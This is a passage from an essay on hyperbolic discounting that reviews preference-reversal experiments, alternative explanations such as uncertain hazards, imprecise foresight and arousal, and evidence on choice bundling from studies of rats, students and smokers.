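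With money, experimenters can at least be sure which reward is larger and which comes sooner. In 1983, Ainslie and Haendel ran the earliest such follow-up that Read and colleagues discuss, with 23 patients in a substance abuse program. Several days before a Friday, the patients chose between a payment on that day and a payment 25 percent larger on the following Monday. On Friday they could choose again. They switched to the Friday payment 26 times and to the Monday payment 4 times. But the first choice was not binding, and patients who had already been through a round or watched others knew this, so they may have given that choice little thought or said what they felt they ought to say.

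In a study published in 2009, Sayman and Öncüler used nearly the same design with 38 business students and got the opposite result, with more than twice as many switches toward waiting as toward the sooner payment. Read and colleagues suspect that the participants in both groups talked among themselves. The recovering addicts could have encouraged one another to get some money for the weekend, while the business students, who were classmates on a negotiation course, could have pointed out to each other which option was worth more.

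Read and colleagues ran two experiments by email, with people who answered alone. In one, 128 people made choices on four consecutive Tuesdays between payments a week apart, such as £20 within a day or £21 in a week, and chose again between the same dated payments as they came closer. In the other, 201 people chose between a $20 gift certificate in three weeks and a $21 certificate in five weeks. Three weeks later they were unexpectedly allowed to choose again, with the $20 certificate now available within the hour, day or night.

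Switches to the sooner payment did not outnumber switches to the later one by more than a couple in either experiment. Yet people in the Tuesday experiment showed the usual effect of an added delay. In the first week, 47 percent chose the sooner payment when it was immediate, and 38 or 39 percent when it was further off. The share choosing each sooner payment did not rise as its date approached, though it should have if that effect reliably predicted reversals.

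Halevy had each student answer all three questions, so he could compare each person's answers. The students were in their first year at the University of British Columbia and had weekly economics tutorials, which made it easy to pay them on time and gave them little reason to doubt that the money would come. They chose between $100 and amounts from $99 to $110 a week later, in one-dollar steps. They first made these choices both for $100 available immediately and for $100 available in four weeks. Four weeks later, they chose again, with the $100 now available immediately. A coin toss decided whether the earlier or the later choice about week four counted.

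Of the 117 students, 56 gave the same answer about week four both times, 37 had become more impatient and 24 more patient. Halevy worried that some might have repeated their answers to hedge against the coin toss, so he ran another version with 59 students in which the second round of choices came as a surprise and was the one that counted. The results were similar.

| Follow-up test | Reward | More impatient later | Same choice | More patient later |
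|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read and van Leeuwen | Snacks | 70 | 125 | 5 |
| Sayman and Öncüler | Money | 29 | 133 | 66 |
| Read and colleagues, four Tuesdays | Money or gift certificates | 44 | 298 | 42 |
| Read and colleagues, three weeks | Gift certificates | 19 | 162 | 20 |
| Halevy, coin toss | Money | 37 | 56 | 24 |
| Halevy, surprise | Money | 22 | 25 | 12 |

The rows for Sayman and Öncüler and for the four Tuesdays count pairs of choices, several from each person, while the other rows count people. Halevy's students were also more likely to be classed as inconsistent, because they counted as consistent only if they switched at exactly the same line of a twelve-line list. If a difference of one dollar counts as no change, 70 of the 117 were consistent, 29 became more impatient and 18 more patient.

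Neither of Halevy's groups leaned toward impatience by more than chance could explain. Pooled, they split 59 to 36 toward impatience. A fair coin would give a split at least that uneven only about one time in forty, so there may be a real tendency in his data, but it is much weaker than the 70 to 5 split for the snacks.

His results also show that the effect of an added delay can be a poor guide to whether an individual will reverse. In the coin-toss version, 22 students were more patient about the distant pair on the first day, as present bias predicts, but 8 of them kept to their choice when week four arrived. Another 25 showed no effect of the added delay but still changed their answers, 18 of them toward impatience. Only 3 of the 117 fitted the textbook case, in which a person is always impatient about today, always more patient about next month, and reverses for that reason alone.

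### Why money is a poor test

O'Donoghue and Rabin's point about borrowing and saving applies to all of these experiments with money. Suppose a student can borrow at the very high rate of 2 percent a week and must choose between $100 today and $104 next week. She should take the $104, borrow $100 to spend today, repay $102 when the money arrives and keep the other $2. Her choice then depends on the interest rate she faces, not on how she discounts pleasure.

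Few people seem to reason this way. Halevy's students wanted, on average, nearly $104 next week in place of $100 today. Compounded over a year, that is a return of more than 500 percent, and anybody with access to ordinary credit should have accepted much less. So their answers don't simply reflect market interest rates. They also don't measure impatience for consumption, because a student who can't borrow will answer according to how much cash she has that week.

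Halevy's data show signs of this. In the coin-toss version, 25 students took the immediate $100 on every line of at least one list, and 18 of them were among the 37 who became more impatient. Halevy suggests that these 25 students were short of cash. If a student's rent falls due between the two sessions and she hadn't planned for it, her circumstances have changed, so her switch doesn't come from the passage of time alone. Among the other 92 students, 19 became more impatient and 22 more patient.

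That last comparison is slightly biased against hyperbolic discounting. The group of 25 included anyone who took every immediate payment in week four, as a student with a strong preference reversal would have done, so excluding the group removes some of the people the theory is about. Read and colleagues had the advantage of asking people for their reasons, and several who had switched to the sooner certificate mentioned unforeseen needs. One had given notice at her job and felt short of money, and another had remembered her husband's birthday.

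Money also gives no pleasure when it arrives. A woman who gets a $20 certificate within the hour may order a book that comes on Thursday and read it next month. Her enjoyment comes later whichever certificate she chooses, so the β-δ model does not predict a reversal. Read and colleagues reply that brain imaging has found the same response to immediate gift certificates as to more basic immediate rewards. This might mean that people find the certificate itself rewarding, though a similar brain response does not establish a similar effect on choice.

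The small sums that psychologists pay out during a laboratory session are an extreme case, because participants can't spend any of the money until the session ends. In *Cardinal Anomalies* (2015), Ainslie notes that people in such experiments don't switch toward the sooner payment as it gets closer, whereas they regularly do when the reward is relief from a loud noise, which they enjoy as it happens. But he also says that people do switch when the money is delayed by weeks, months or years. If cash is a bad stand-in for consumption, then the failure of Read and colleagues to find reversals is only weak evidence against hyperbolic discounting. The added-delay experiments with money, including the one with $50 and $100 that Ainslie used against the β-δ model, would then also provide little support for it.

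Ainslie can answer with his view that people have to learn shallow discounting, and that rewards that prompt mental arithmetic, such as money, bring out these trained preferences and hide the spontaneous ones. Read and colleagues accept that people may have conflicting attitudes to delay, but see no reason to treat the impatient one as more fundamental. They have a point, because if Ainslie can attribute every patient choice to training and every impatient one to nature, no result with money could count against his theory. His claim is easier to test with rewards that people can't borrow, save or put off using.

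Unlike money, the time needed for unpleasant work can't be borrowed from someone else. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger asked people to make decisions about effort and money, first in advance and again when the time came. Halevy reports that people as a group were inconsistent about effort but consistent about money, as we would expect if the bias applies to experiences and money only stands in for them.

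Halevy doubts that the difference between effort and money caused this. Participants made their advance decisions about effort in the laboratory and their later ones online, so the setting changed as well as the date. The lottery that determined which decision would count was also weighted unequally, and he cites evidence that such risks affect people's answers in this kind of task. When Augenblick and his colleagues ran a replication without the unequal weighting, the shift in effort was significant only at high interest rates, when putting work off meant doing much more of it.

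## Other explanations of the same reversals

A hyperbola can fit a person's answers without describing what she wants. She may give distant rewards little weight because she doubts they will come, compares dates crudely, can't picture the rewards well, or is hungry. Each account reproduces some of the data behind hyperbolic discounting, but they lead to different predictions about whether the drinker will ever break her resolution and whether she will want to empty the bottle at breakfast.

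### Uncertain hazards

Suppose a delayed reward might vanish before it arrives, with a constant risk of λ per day. Its chance of lasting t days is e^(−λt), so someone who cares only about the average payoff should discount it exponentially. In *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, Sozou (1998) considered what happens when the person doesn't know λ. A creditor who is unsure how risky a debtor is faces this problem. The solution given in *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* is to weight each possible risk by the probability that it is the true one.

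Let her beliefs about λ follow an exponential distribution with mean k, so that she thinks low risks likelier than high ones:

f(λ) = (1/k)·e^(−λ/k)

The chance that the reward lasts t days is the average of e^(−λt) over this distribution:

∫₀^∞ (1/k)·e^(−λ/k)·e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k)/(1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt)

This is Mazur's formula, except that k is now an expected risk instead of a degree of impatience. The curve flattens because a reward that survives a long wait probably faced little risk all along, so high values of the hazard rate λ matter less at longer delays.

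The same reasoning applies as the days pass. If s days go by without a loss, she should lower her estimate of the risk, and Bayes' rule changes her k to k/(1 + ks). The earlier rewards were 50 and 100, ten days apart. With k at 0.2, twenty days before the smaller-sooner reward (SS) is due, it is worth 10 and the larger-later one (LL) is worth 14.3. When SS arrives, her k has fallen to 0.04. LL is then worth 71.4 instead of the 33.3 it would be worth if k were still 0.2, so she still prefers it to 50.

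This holds for any amounts. If SS is due T days after she makes her plan, and LL comes Δ days later, the value of LL divided by the value of SS on every later day is

(L/S)·(1 + kT)/(1 + k(T + Δ))

The number of days that have passed does not appear in it. Her original plan already allowed for what she would learn by waiting safely, so she never reverses.

That calculation assumes that a single event would destroy both rewards. If each can vanish separately, the survival of both is even stronger evidence that the risk is low, and LL's lead grows from 43 percent to 64 percent by the time SS arrives. Dasgupta and Maskin (2005), in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, conclude that Sozou's model predicts "just the opposite" of a broken resolution. Under this model, someone who plans in February to spend seven hours on her taxes on April 1 rather than eight hours on April 15 should grow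 more determined as April approaches. They point out that economists use "hyperbolic discounting" both for a difference between near and distant pairs of rewards and for a change of mind about one pair. Sozou's model yields only the first.

She could still break her resolution in two cases. She might fail to update and keep using a k of 0.2 after weeks without a loss, and would then switch five days before SS, exactly as a hyperbolic discounter does. Or the risk might be drawn afresh on the day SS arrives, say because a new debtor takes over the debt, so that she can infer nothing from the safe weeks about the next ten days. The second case works only if the change surprises her. If she had expected it, LL would have been worth 6.7 to her at the start, against 10 for SS, and she would never have planned to wait. But if it does surprise her, she has new information, so her switch is not a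 preference reversal in the strict sense.

On the hazard account, a convincing guarantee should make people much more patient. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* restates the account as two testable assumptions: people's estimates of the chance of getting a reward fall hyperbolically with delay, and people value the reward at its amount times that chance, with no separate discount for the delay itself.

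The known risks look too small to explain the impatience that experimenters measure. Tannira and Bettencourt report that mortality alone predicts discount rates ten to a hundred times lower than those observed in people and animals. The drinker does not doubt that she will be alive tomorrow morning. Halevy's students were very impatient even though they had little reason to doubt that he would pay them.

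### Rewards that may come early or keep growing

Dasgupta and Maskin do derive a change of mind from uncertainty, in their case about when the reward will arrive. They imagine a blackbird that can watch only one of two bushes. Suppose the raspberries are worth 8 and due to ripen in ten hours, while the blackberries are worth 10 and due in twenty. Each crop has a 4 percent chance of ripening in any given hour before its due time, and crows may strip the bushes at a constant rate of 5 percent an hour. By their formula, the blackberries are worth 5.8 at the start and the raspberries 5.4, so the bird watches the blackberries. If nothing has ripened ten hours later, the raspberries are due and worth 8, while the blackberries are worth only 7.3, so the bird should switch to the raspberries.

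Much of the blackberries' appeal came from the chance that they would ripen early, and that appeal shrinks with each hour that passes without ripe fruit. The raspberries also lose some of this appeal, but less, because they had less of it to begin with. Because the bird gains by switching, it has no reason to commit to the blackberries in advance.

The drinker's wine and hangover, by contrast, both arrive at known times. Dasgupta and Maskin argue that evolution gave animals urges suited to the usual case, in which dates are uncertain, and that these urges mislead them when dates are fixed. An animal that repeatedly faces fixed dates can then gain by precommitting, as pigeons have learned to do. For fixed dates, this account predicts much the same behavior as hyperbolic discounting, so it is better read as a theory of where the preference came from than as a rival to it.

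Tannira and Bettencourt explain apparent anomalies by how rewards grow as well as by the risks to them. In one of their examples, a person discounts at a constant 5 percent per unit of time, and a reward grows by the same amount in each unit. Offered the reward at time 15 or time 20, she waits, because it grows by a third and she needs only 28 percent growth to make waiting worthwhile. Offered it at time 20 or time 25, she takes it at 20, even though her discount rate is the same, because it would grow by only a quarter.

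But these are two different pairs of rewards. If someone had asked her at time 0 to choose between times 20 and 25, she would also have chosen 20, so she has not broken a plan. Tannira and Bettencourt also derive the hyperbola by averaging over many hazards, and Sozou's result is a special case of theirs. The argument about updating also applies to their derivation if the hazards are fixed and the person learns about them. They acknowledge that they have not derived the present bias of the β-δ model.

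Their framework is more useful as a warning about measurement. Unlike money, food spoils, so a person could look more impatient about food even if she discounted both at the same rate. They recommend that experimenters vary a reward's growth and spoilage separately from the risk of losing it.

### How people compare intervals and dates

Most discount curves come from waits that begin today, so a longer delay is also a longer interval. Suppose a woman wants 20 percent more for any six-month wait and 30 percent more for any twelve-month wait. Over two successive six-month waits, she would want 44 percent more in total. Her yearly rate therefore seems to fall as the delay gets longer, and a hyperbola will fit her answers well. But she wants the same 20 percent for a six-month wait whenever it starts, so her preference never reverses.

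Read named this pattern subadditive discounting in 2001. It predicts that impatience depends on the length of the interval, not on how soon it begins. Enke, Graeber and Oprea tested for it in *Complexity and Time* (2024) by asking people about a period of eight or twelve months and about each half separately, and they found a strong effect. Subadditivity therefore probably explains some of the bend in fitted discount curves. It can't explain why an added delay made people more patient in Keren and Roelofsma's experiment, where the interval between the payments stayed the same.

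The economist Ariel Rubinstein objects to discount functions altogether. In *“Economics and Psychology”?* (2003), he suggests that people first check whether one option is both larger and sooner. If neither is, they look for a similarity. If only the dates seem alike, they take the larger sum, and if only the sums seem alike, they take the earlier date. They weigh the sums against the dates only when this fails. Today and a year from now seem very different, but ten and eleven years from now seem much the same, so people look patient when choosing between the distant dates.

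Rubinstein then looked for choices that would violate hyperbolic discounting as well as exponential discounting. He asked 222 students to choose between $467.00 in June 2004 and $607.07 a year later, and 55 percent chose to wait. He asked another 234 to choose between $467.00 on June 16, 2005, and $467.39 the next day, and 54 percent refused to wait. Under hyperbolic discounting, a student who refuses to wait a day for 39 cents in 2005 should also refuse on every earlier day, because she discounts nearer days more heavily. She should therefore require at least $142.35 to wait a year, but most students in the first group chose to wait a year for $140.07.

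As each student answered only one question, these percentages imply only that at least 9 percent would have contradicted the theory. A second experiment compared the same people's answers. Of 81 Princeton students, 19 preferred $997 in November to $1,000 in December but turned down the same one-month advance when it applied to four payments at once. Hyperbolic discounting rules out that combination. In a third experiment, 43 percent refused a $2 discount to wait one extra day for a stereo due in sixty days, while only 31 percent refused a $120 discount to wait sixty extra days for one due tomorrow.

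Similarity explains these results, since 39 cents and $2 both seem negligible next to the full price. Judging options by similarity could also produce a real change of mind, if twenty days and thirty days seem alike but "now" and "in ten days" do not. Giving calendar dates instead of delays might then prevent the reversal, because June 17 and June 27 look equally alike whenever someone reads them. Hyperbolic discounting predicts no difference between dates and delays.

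But Rubinstein's questions concern small differences between numbers on a screen. The drinker has no numbers to compare, and neither did Ainslie and Herrnstein's pigeons, which also switched their choices as the delays changed. Rubinstein considers the inference from pigeons to people tenuous. He grants that the β-δ formula captures something real about how people treat the present as special, and mainly objects to treating people as if they maximized the formula.

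### Imprecise foresight and plain error

Laibson, whose 1997 paper made the β-δ model popular among economists, later helped develop a theory in which nobody discounts at all. Gabaix and Laibson (2022), in *Myopia and Discounting*, describe a perfectly patient person who has to estimate how good a future reward will be. She begins with a general expectation about rewards of that kind, with mean μ and variance σ_u². Then she imagines this particular one. What she imagines is right on average but noisy, and the variance of the noise grows with the delay, as σ_ε²·t. A good Bayesian gives the imagined value a weight of

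σ_u²/(σ_u² + σ_ε²·t) = 1/(1 + αt), where α = σ_ε²/σ_u²

If μ is zero, her average estimate of a reward worth u is u/(1 + αt), which is again a hyperbola. If α is 0.2 a day, her average estimates of the rewards of 50 and 100 cross five days before SS is due, and she will usually change her mind.

She won't want to precommit, however, because she expects her later choice to be better informed. If μ is not zero, the theory also predicts, as discounting does not, that a bad event can look good from far away, because distance pulls an estimate toward the average for its kind. In one of Gabaix and Laibson's examples, the average is 1, and an event really worth −1 seems worth having if it is more than ten periods off. A hyperbolic discounter would see the same event as a small loss at any distance.

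The theory accounts well for how much patience varies with the task. In one study Gabaix and Laibson cite, monkeys choosing on a computer screen discounted by about 10 percent per second when the choices were abstract, and hardly at all when the same intervals were part of a foraging problem. In another, people chose more patiently if they had an hour to think before dividing up unpleasant work. Gabaix and Laibson also note that businesses sell few commitment devices, and that in most experiments people want them only weakly and pay little or nothing for them.

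The drinker is hard for this theory to explain. Only someone who knows what the evening's wine and the next day's clear head are worth can predict her changes of mind, and after a hundred such evenings she should know their worth herself. Experience should remove the noise, and the reversals with it, yet Cheever kept drinking whiskey for years while recording the effects in his journal.

Enke and colleagues gave 500 people choices about delayed payments and matching choices that involved no waiting. For example, the match for $42 in twelve months was an immediate payment of $42 "shrunk" by 4 percent twelve times. That comes to $25.73, and anyone who values it differently is making a mistake that could cost her money.

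People undervalued payments that shrank a few times and overvalued those that shrank many times. The yearly impatience implied by their answers fell by 5.6 percentage points for each additional year of real delay, and by 4.8 points for each additional twelve steps of shrinking. Fitting the β-δ model to the shrinking task gave a β of 0.85, although the task involved no delay. People who undervalued shrunken payments also tended to undervalue delayed ones, with a correlation of 0.34.

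Enke and colleagues asked another 645 people how sure they were of their answers about delayed payments, and repeated some of the questions. Impatience declined only a tenth as much in choices that people were sure of and made the same way twice as it did in the rest. For 302 others, they replaced the amounts or dates with sums to work out in 25 seconds, such as (4*8/2)+(8*9/2)−12 for $40. This made the answers more hyperbolic. The delayed payments in these tests were hypothetical, but doubt was also associated with hyperbolic answers in a version with real food vouchers. Enke and Graeber's *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice* links the same kind of doubt to hyperbolic choices in which neither payment is immediate, a pattern the β-δ model can't produce.

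This is strong evidence that much of the bend in curves fitted to money comes from error. It is much weaker evidence that error explains the effect of an added delay. When Enke and colleagues moved both payments four to six months later, yearly impatience fell by 4.2 percentage points. When they added the equivalent number of steps to both shrunken payments, it rose by 3.8 points. People's doubts about their answers didn't predict the size of the effect either. So people do seem to give the present some special weight, but much less than the fitted curves suggest.

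### Bodily arousal

In 1996, Loewenstein proposed that people become impatient when something arouses an appetite or emotion. Nearness to a reward can do this, but so can a smell, a memory or a missed meal, so a person's preference could switch however far off the reward is, and switch back before it arrives. There is good evidence that arousal matters. Ainslie accepts the results of experiments in which aroused people favored the sooner reward, and *Hunger increases delay discounting of food and non-food rewards* reports that hungry people become more impatient even about things they can't eat. A fixed discount function can't represent this effect, because arousal changes people's choices while the delays and amounts stay the same.

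Ainslie replies, as he does to the β-δ model, that arousal explains only some lapses, because people often lapse without being aroused and often foresee the lapse. But a foreseen lapse can still involve arousal, since a drinker may know at breakfast that she will crave wine at eight. The snack experiment is better evidence for Ainslie, because many employees who had just eaten on both occasions still switched away from fruit.

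### Observations that would separate the accounts

In the most informative experiment, researchers would ask the same people twice about the same two rewards and find out whether they want to rule out the smaller, sooner one in advance.

| Account | Choice when SS is close | Would pay to rule out SS? | What should reduce switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic preference | Switches to SS | Yes, if she foresees the switch | Precommitment |
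| Uncertain hazard, with updating | Keeps to her plan | No | Nothing to reduce |
| Possible early arrival | Switches if LL has not come early | No, because switching pays | Known dates, once she learns to trust them |
| Subadditive discounting | Keeps to her plan | No | Nothing to reduce |
| Similarity | May switch when the dates stop seeming alike | Only if she foresees the switch | Calendar dates in place of delays |
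| Imprecise foresight | Usually switches | No | Experience and time to think |
| Arousal | Switches when aroused, near or far | Yes, if she foresees the arousal | A meal, or no cues |

Practice would be the best way to separate hyperbolic preference from imprecise foresight. An experimenter could offer people the same snacks, including chocolate, every week for months, so that they knew exactly how each choice would turn out. If they stopped switching, they had probably been misjudging the rewards. If they kept switching and gave up something each week to have the chocolate taken off the list, poor foresight would not explain their behavior well. To test whether arousal explains the switching, the experimenter could feed half of them before every choice.

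Ainslie's experiment with the early key comes closest to this so far. The dates were fixed, the birds had plenty of practice, and three of the ten pecked a key that did nothing but block the temptation. Imprecise foresight can't easily explain why those three did so, but arousal might, if the sight of the tempting key made the birds hungrier.

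## Why choosing a whole series makes people more patient

The woman with a k of 0.2 a day takes 50 today even though 100 is only ten days away, and if the same choice comes up next month, she will take the 50 again. Ainslie predicted that bundling these choices could lead her to wait every time, even though her k and the rewards in each pair are unchanged.

The prediction assumes that a series is worth the sum of what its rewards are worth separately:

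V = A₁/(1 + kD₁) + A₂/(1 + kD₂) + … + Aₙ/(1 + kDₙ)

Ainslie cites studies by Mazur and by the psychologist Kris Kirby as evidence that delayed rewards do add up in this way.

### Adding up the pairs

Suppose that every thirty days a person can choose between a reward of 50 and a reward of 100 that comes ten days later. In today's pair, the smaller-sooner reward (SS) is worth 50 and the larger-later one (LL) is worth 33.3, so SS leads by 16.7. In the next pair, SS is thirty days away and worth 7.1 today, while LL is forty days away and worth 11.1, so LL leads by 4.0. LL also leads in every later pair, but by less each time.

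| Future pairs included | LL's lead in the last of them | LL's total lead in future pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 6.8 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 8.9 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 12.0 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 16.1 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 16.9 |

SS leads by 16.7 today. LL's combined advantage over the next nine pairs is slightly less than that, but adding a tenth pair makes it greater. So if she must make a single choice for today and the next ten occasions, she chooses LL.

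Bundling works here because her curves cross at five days and every future pair is further away than that. She already prefers the larger, later reward in all of those pairs, and together those preferences outweigh the one she has today. How many pairs she needs depends on how often they come. If they came every ten days, five future pairs would be enough. For the drinker, who chooses every evening, a week might be enough. With the earlier values of 6 for the wine and 10 for the clear day twelve hours later, and k at 0.1 per hour, the wine leads by about 1.5 tonight, but the clear day's leads over the next five evenings add up to more than that.

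The sum of a hyperbolic series has no upper limit, so in principle a long enough series favors LL whenever LL is larger than SS. But if LL were 60 instead of 100, the woman would need a series of more than 400 million monthly pairs. Bundling can help someone who would otherwise give up a much larger reward for a smaller one, but it won't make her wait ten days for a slightly larger one.

### Bundling with other discount functions

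For an exponential discounter, the same series of SS rewards is worth

S·(1 + δ^30 + δ^60 + …)

and the series of LL rewards is worth

L·δ^10·(1 + δ^30 + δ^60 + …)

The brackets are identical, so the ratio between the two series is (L/S)·δ^10, the same as for a single pair. If she prefers SS in a single pair, she therefore prefers it for a series of any length.

Ainslie compares the total value of a series of rewards on the hyperbolic and exponential curves. In his example, ten rewards, each of size 10, arrive ten time units apart, starting ten units from now. He sets k at 0.9 and δ at 0.794, so that the first reward is worth 1 now on either curve. On the hyperbolic curve, the next two are worth 0.53 and 0.36, and all ten total 3.08. On the exponential curve, the next two are worth 0.1 and 0.01, and all ten total 1.11. Adding more rewards would keep raising the hyperbolic total, but the exponential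 total would never reach 1.12.

He uses the same figures against the β-δ model, since β applies only once and the rest of the curve is exponential. But the result depends heavily on δ. With β at 0.6 and δ at 0.98 a day, as in the earlier example, SS leads by 1.0 today and LL leads by 10.4 in the next pair, so bundling two pairs is enough to make LL the better choice. If δ is 0.94 instead, SS leads by 17.7 today, and an endless series of future pairs gives LL a total lead of only 0.43, so no bundle is large enough.

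Ainslie grants that a β-δ discounter can gain from bundling if her δ is already gentle, but he objects that the model doesn't explain where a gentle δ comes from. An economist who measures δ without explaining its origin can still predict that bundling will make people more patient. Evidence that it does would therefore count against a single exponential curve, but may not count against the β-δ model.

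### Pizza, sugar water and money

In 2001 Kirby and Barbarose Guastello tested the prediction on undergraduates, in an experiment that Ainslie describes. They used an auction to find the smallest sooner sum that each student preferred to a larger, later one, so everyone started out leaning slightly toward SS. They then offered five of these choices, several days apart. Some students made each choice as it came up, while others had to choose for all five occasions at the time of the first. A much larger share of those who chose all at once took LL. (A third group, who chose each time but heard that their first choice was the best sign of the later ones, came out in between.)

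Kirby and Guastello found the same pattern with slices of pizza, so the effect isn't limited to money, which people can borrow and save.

Ainslie wanted to know whether the effect needs human reasoning. In *Building blocks of self-control*, Ainslie and Monterosso (2003) gave eight rats two levers. The left lever immediately delivered 25 to 150 microliters of sugar water, depending on the session, and the right lever delivered 150 microliters after three seconds. In half of the 72 sessions, one press brought one drink, and in the other half it brought the chosen drink three times, six seconds apart, with the same delay each time.

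The rats chose the delayed drink substantially more often in the bundled sessions when the immediate drink was 50, 75 or 100 microliters, the sizes at which they did not overwhelmingly prefer one lever. The difference was clear in the first 36 sessions and smaller, though still statistically significant, in the last 36. Thirst is unlikely to explain the difference, since the rats drank until they'd had enough and took about 55 drinks per session under either arrangement.

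The additive formula predicts roughly how large the effect should be. A rat that is indifferent between 75 microliters now and 150 after three seconds has a k of one third per second. With three drinks per press, the formula predicts that the immediate amount at which the rat is indifferent will rise to about 90 microliters, whereas for an exponential discounter it would stay at 75.

Each drink had a six-second cycle in both kinds of session, so a rat that pressed the right lever three times in a row in an ordinary session got almost the same drinks at almost the same times as a rat that pressed it once in a bundled session. If the rats had treated their separate presses as a series, they should have chosen similarly in both kinds of session. But they became more patient only when the apparatus joined the drinks together.

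In *The relationship between addiction and reward bundling* (2011), Hofmeyr, Ainslie and colleagues asked whether bundling helps people prone to addiction more than others. They expected that it would, because people without that tendency might already think of their choices as a series. Thirty regular smokers and thirty non-smokers at the University of Cape Town chose between smaller, sooner and larger, later payments on four occasions, two weeks apart, and received what they chose. Smokers whose first choice settled all four took the larger, later payment more often than smokers who chose afresh each time. Merely suggesting that smokers think of the series also helped. Neither method changed non-smokers' choices in this way.

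According to Ainslie, the sooner payment in this experiment came a day after the choice and the later one after ten days. If "the present" means today, β applies to both payments and cancels, so the β-δ model predicts no effect of bundling. The smokers' result therefore fits the hyperbola better, unless "the present" lasts more than a day. But the thirty smokers were divided among three conditions, and about ten per condition is too few to decide between the two discount functions.

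The explanation for the non-smokers also fits poorly with the other evidence. Kirby and Guastello didn't select their undergraduates by whether they smoked, and bundling made them a good deal more patient. If non-smokers in general had already learned to think of their choices as a series, it is hard to see why those students responded so strongly.

In *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting*, Scholten, Scheres and colleagues (2019) reviewed 151 experiments on ways to make people more patient about money. Only four of them tested bundling, although Ainslie had published the idea in 1975, and three of those four had positive results.

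### Is it the series or the size of the prize?

In these experiments, a decision about five payments involves more money than a decision about one. People discount large sums less steeply than small ones, so the larger total might explain why they became more patient. Stein and Madden (2021), in *Choice bundling, unpacked*, point out that researchers have rarely found this effect of size in animals, so it is less likely to explain the results in rats. To rule it out in people, they kept the total the same and divided it into smaller payments.

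The participants were 252 American adults recruited online. The basic choice was between $500 now and $1,000 after a delay, which started at three weeks. A program adjusted the delay after each answer and estimated, after five answers, the delay at which the person would find the two options equally good. A longer estimated delay means more patience.

In the three-payment version, a person with a delay of three weeks chose between three payments of about $167 (now, in three weeks and in six weeks) and three of about $333 (in three, six and nine weeks). The nine-payment version split the same totals of $500 and $1,000 into nine equal payments. Everyone answered all three versions, about half starting with single payments and half with nine. Stein and Madden left 30 people out of the main analysis because those people had chosen $500 over $1,000 when both were available immediately, but including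 them did not change the conclusions.

Under the additive formula, a person choosing between single payments is indifferent when the delay equals 1/k. For bundles, that delay should be about 1.53 times as long with three payments and 2.45 times as long with nine, whatever her k is. The predictions in the last column are the average delay for single payments multiplied by these factors.

| Payments per choice | Average delay at indifference | Delay predicted from the single-payment average |
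|---|---|---|
| 1 | 266 days | – |
| 3 | 443 days | 407 days |
| 9 | 715 days | 653 days |

Averaging the logarithms of people's delays keeps a few very patient people from dominating the averages. Patience clearly increased at each step even though the total sums never changed, so the size of the prize can't fully explain why bundling makes people more patient.

The second step, from three payments to nine, is hard to explain with the β-δ model. In that model, a person would wait for the single $1,000 only if her β was above one half. With a β that high, going from three payments to nine should lengthen the delay by less than a quarter, because the later payments add so little. The average delay grew by 62 percent, close to the 61 percent that the hyperbola predicts.

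The formula fits individuals less well than that agreement suggests. When Stein and Madden compared each person's delays with the formula's predictions, the average error did not differ significantly from zero. That doesn't establish that there was no error, so they also tested whether the average was reliably within a tenth of a standard deviation of zero, and the test did not show that it was. Individual errors varied widely, with a standard deviation corresponding to a factor of about seven for three payments and about nine for nine payments. Some of this variation comes from the procedure, which could record only 32 different delays between an hour and 25 years. Still, like the fitted curves in the reversal experiments, the additive formula describes the average person much better than any particular person.

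People who began with nine payments were more patient overall than people who began with one, perhaps because they carried a way of thinking about the choice from one version to the next. But the effect of bundling did not differ significantly between the two orders.

All of these choices were hypothetical. Participants earned $1.50, typically for about six minutes' work, regardless of how they answered the questions about $1,000. Some of the questions were also hard to take seriously. In the nine-payment version, the longest possible delay put the last payment 225 years away, though at the average delay it was a more believable 17.6 years away.

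A participant in a hurry could also have become more patient without adding up any discounted values. In the three-payment example, both options pay something in three weeks and in six weeks, and the patient option pays twice as much on both dates. SS pays more only today. Someone who compares the options date by date, much as Rubinstein's similarity rule suggests, could easily conclude that the patient option is better because it pays more on most dates, and with nine payments it pays more on even more dates. An experimenter could test this by spacing the payments so that the two options never pay on the same day.

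### Bundled losses

A smoker's decision is more about avoiding a series of losses, such as being short of breath every winter, than about winning a prize. *Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains* (Stein, Brown and colleagues, 2022) tested whether bundling also works for losses.

With losses, the patient choice is the smaller, sooner one. Suppose a man must lose either $450 now or $900 in a year, and his k is 0.003 a day. The later loss feels like losing $430 today, so he puts it off. If he must instead lose either $150 now and in each of the next two years, or $300 in each of the next three years, the discounted totals are $269 and $307, so he would rather start paying the smaller amounts today.

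Stein and colleagues studied 302 people who smoked at least ten cigarettes a day. About half answered questions about gaining money and the rest about losing it, and the money was again hypothetical. For each person, the researchers first estimated the delay at which $900 lost half its value. They then used that delay as the gap between payments and looked for the immediate amount that the person treated as equal to the delayed $900. As before, they divided the same total into one, three or nine parts.

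Bundling made smokers give more weight to the later amounts, and the effect was larger for losses than for gains. The additive formula can't explain this difference, because it treats gains and losses alike. The smokers also discounted single losses less steeply than single gains, but Stein and colleagues had allowed for this when they fitted the delays to each person.

Unlike in the earlier study, nine parts had no reliably larger effect than three. The formula predicts equivalent amounts of $450, $532 and $614 for one, three and nine parts, so the increase from three to nine should have been visible. But the averages for a single payment were already above $540. Stein and colleagues suspect that the two methods they combined measure discounting differently, and that their single measurement at each bundle size was too crude to detect a further increase. The argument that the 62 percent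 rise counts against the β-δ model therefore rests on one survey about hypothetical choices.

They also note that bundling is closely related to adding a delay to both rewards. Each later pair in a bundle is the first pair with a delay added, and the bundle adds up the results. Evidence from bundling therefore has the same main limitation as evidence from added delays, which is that nobody gets to reconsider a distant pair as it comes closer.

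Bundling also doesn't show why the curve is hyperbolic. A woman whose curve came only from uncertainty about the hazard rate, as in Sozou's model, would never break a plan, but she should still choose the larger, later rewards (LL) for the bundle of eleven pairs because expected values add up.

### When nothing ties the choices together

In every experiment where one choice settled the whole series, the experimenter or the apparatus enforced that choice. A student who chose the larger, later reward for five occasions could not take the smaller, sooner one on the first occasion and then be patient on the other four. Outside the laboratory, hardly anything prevents this. A drinker can have wine tonight and resolve to abstain from tomorrow on.

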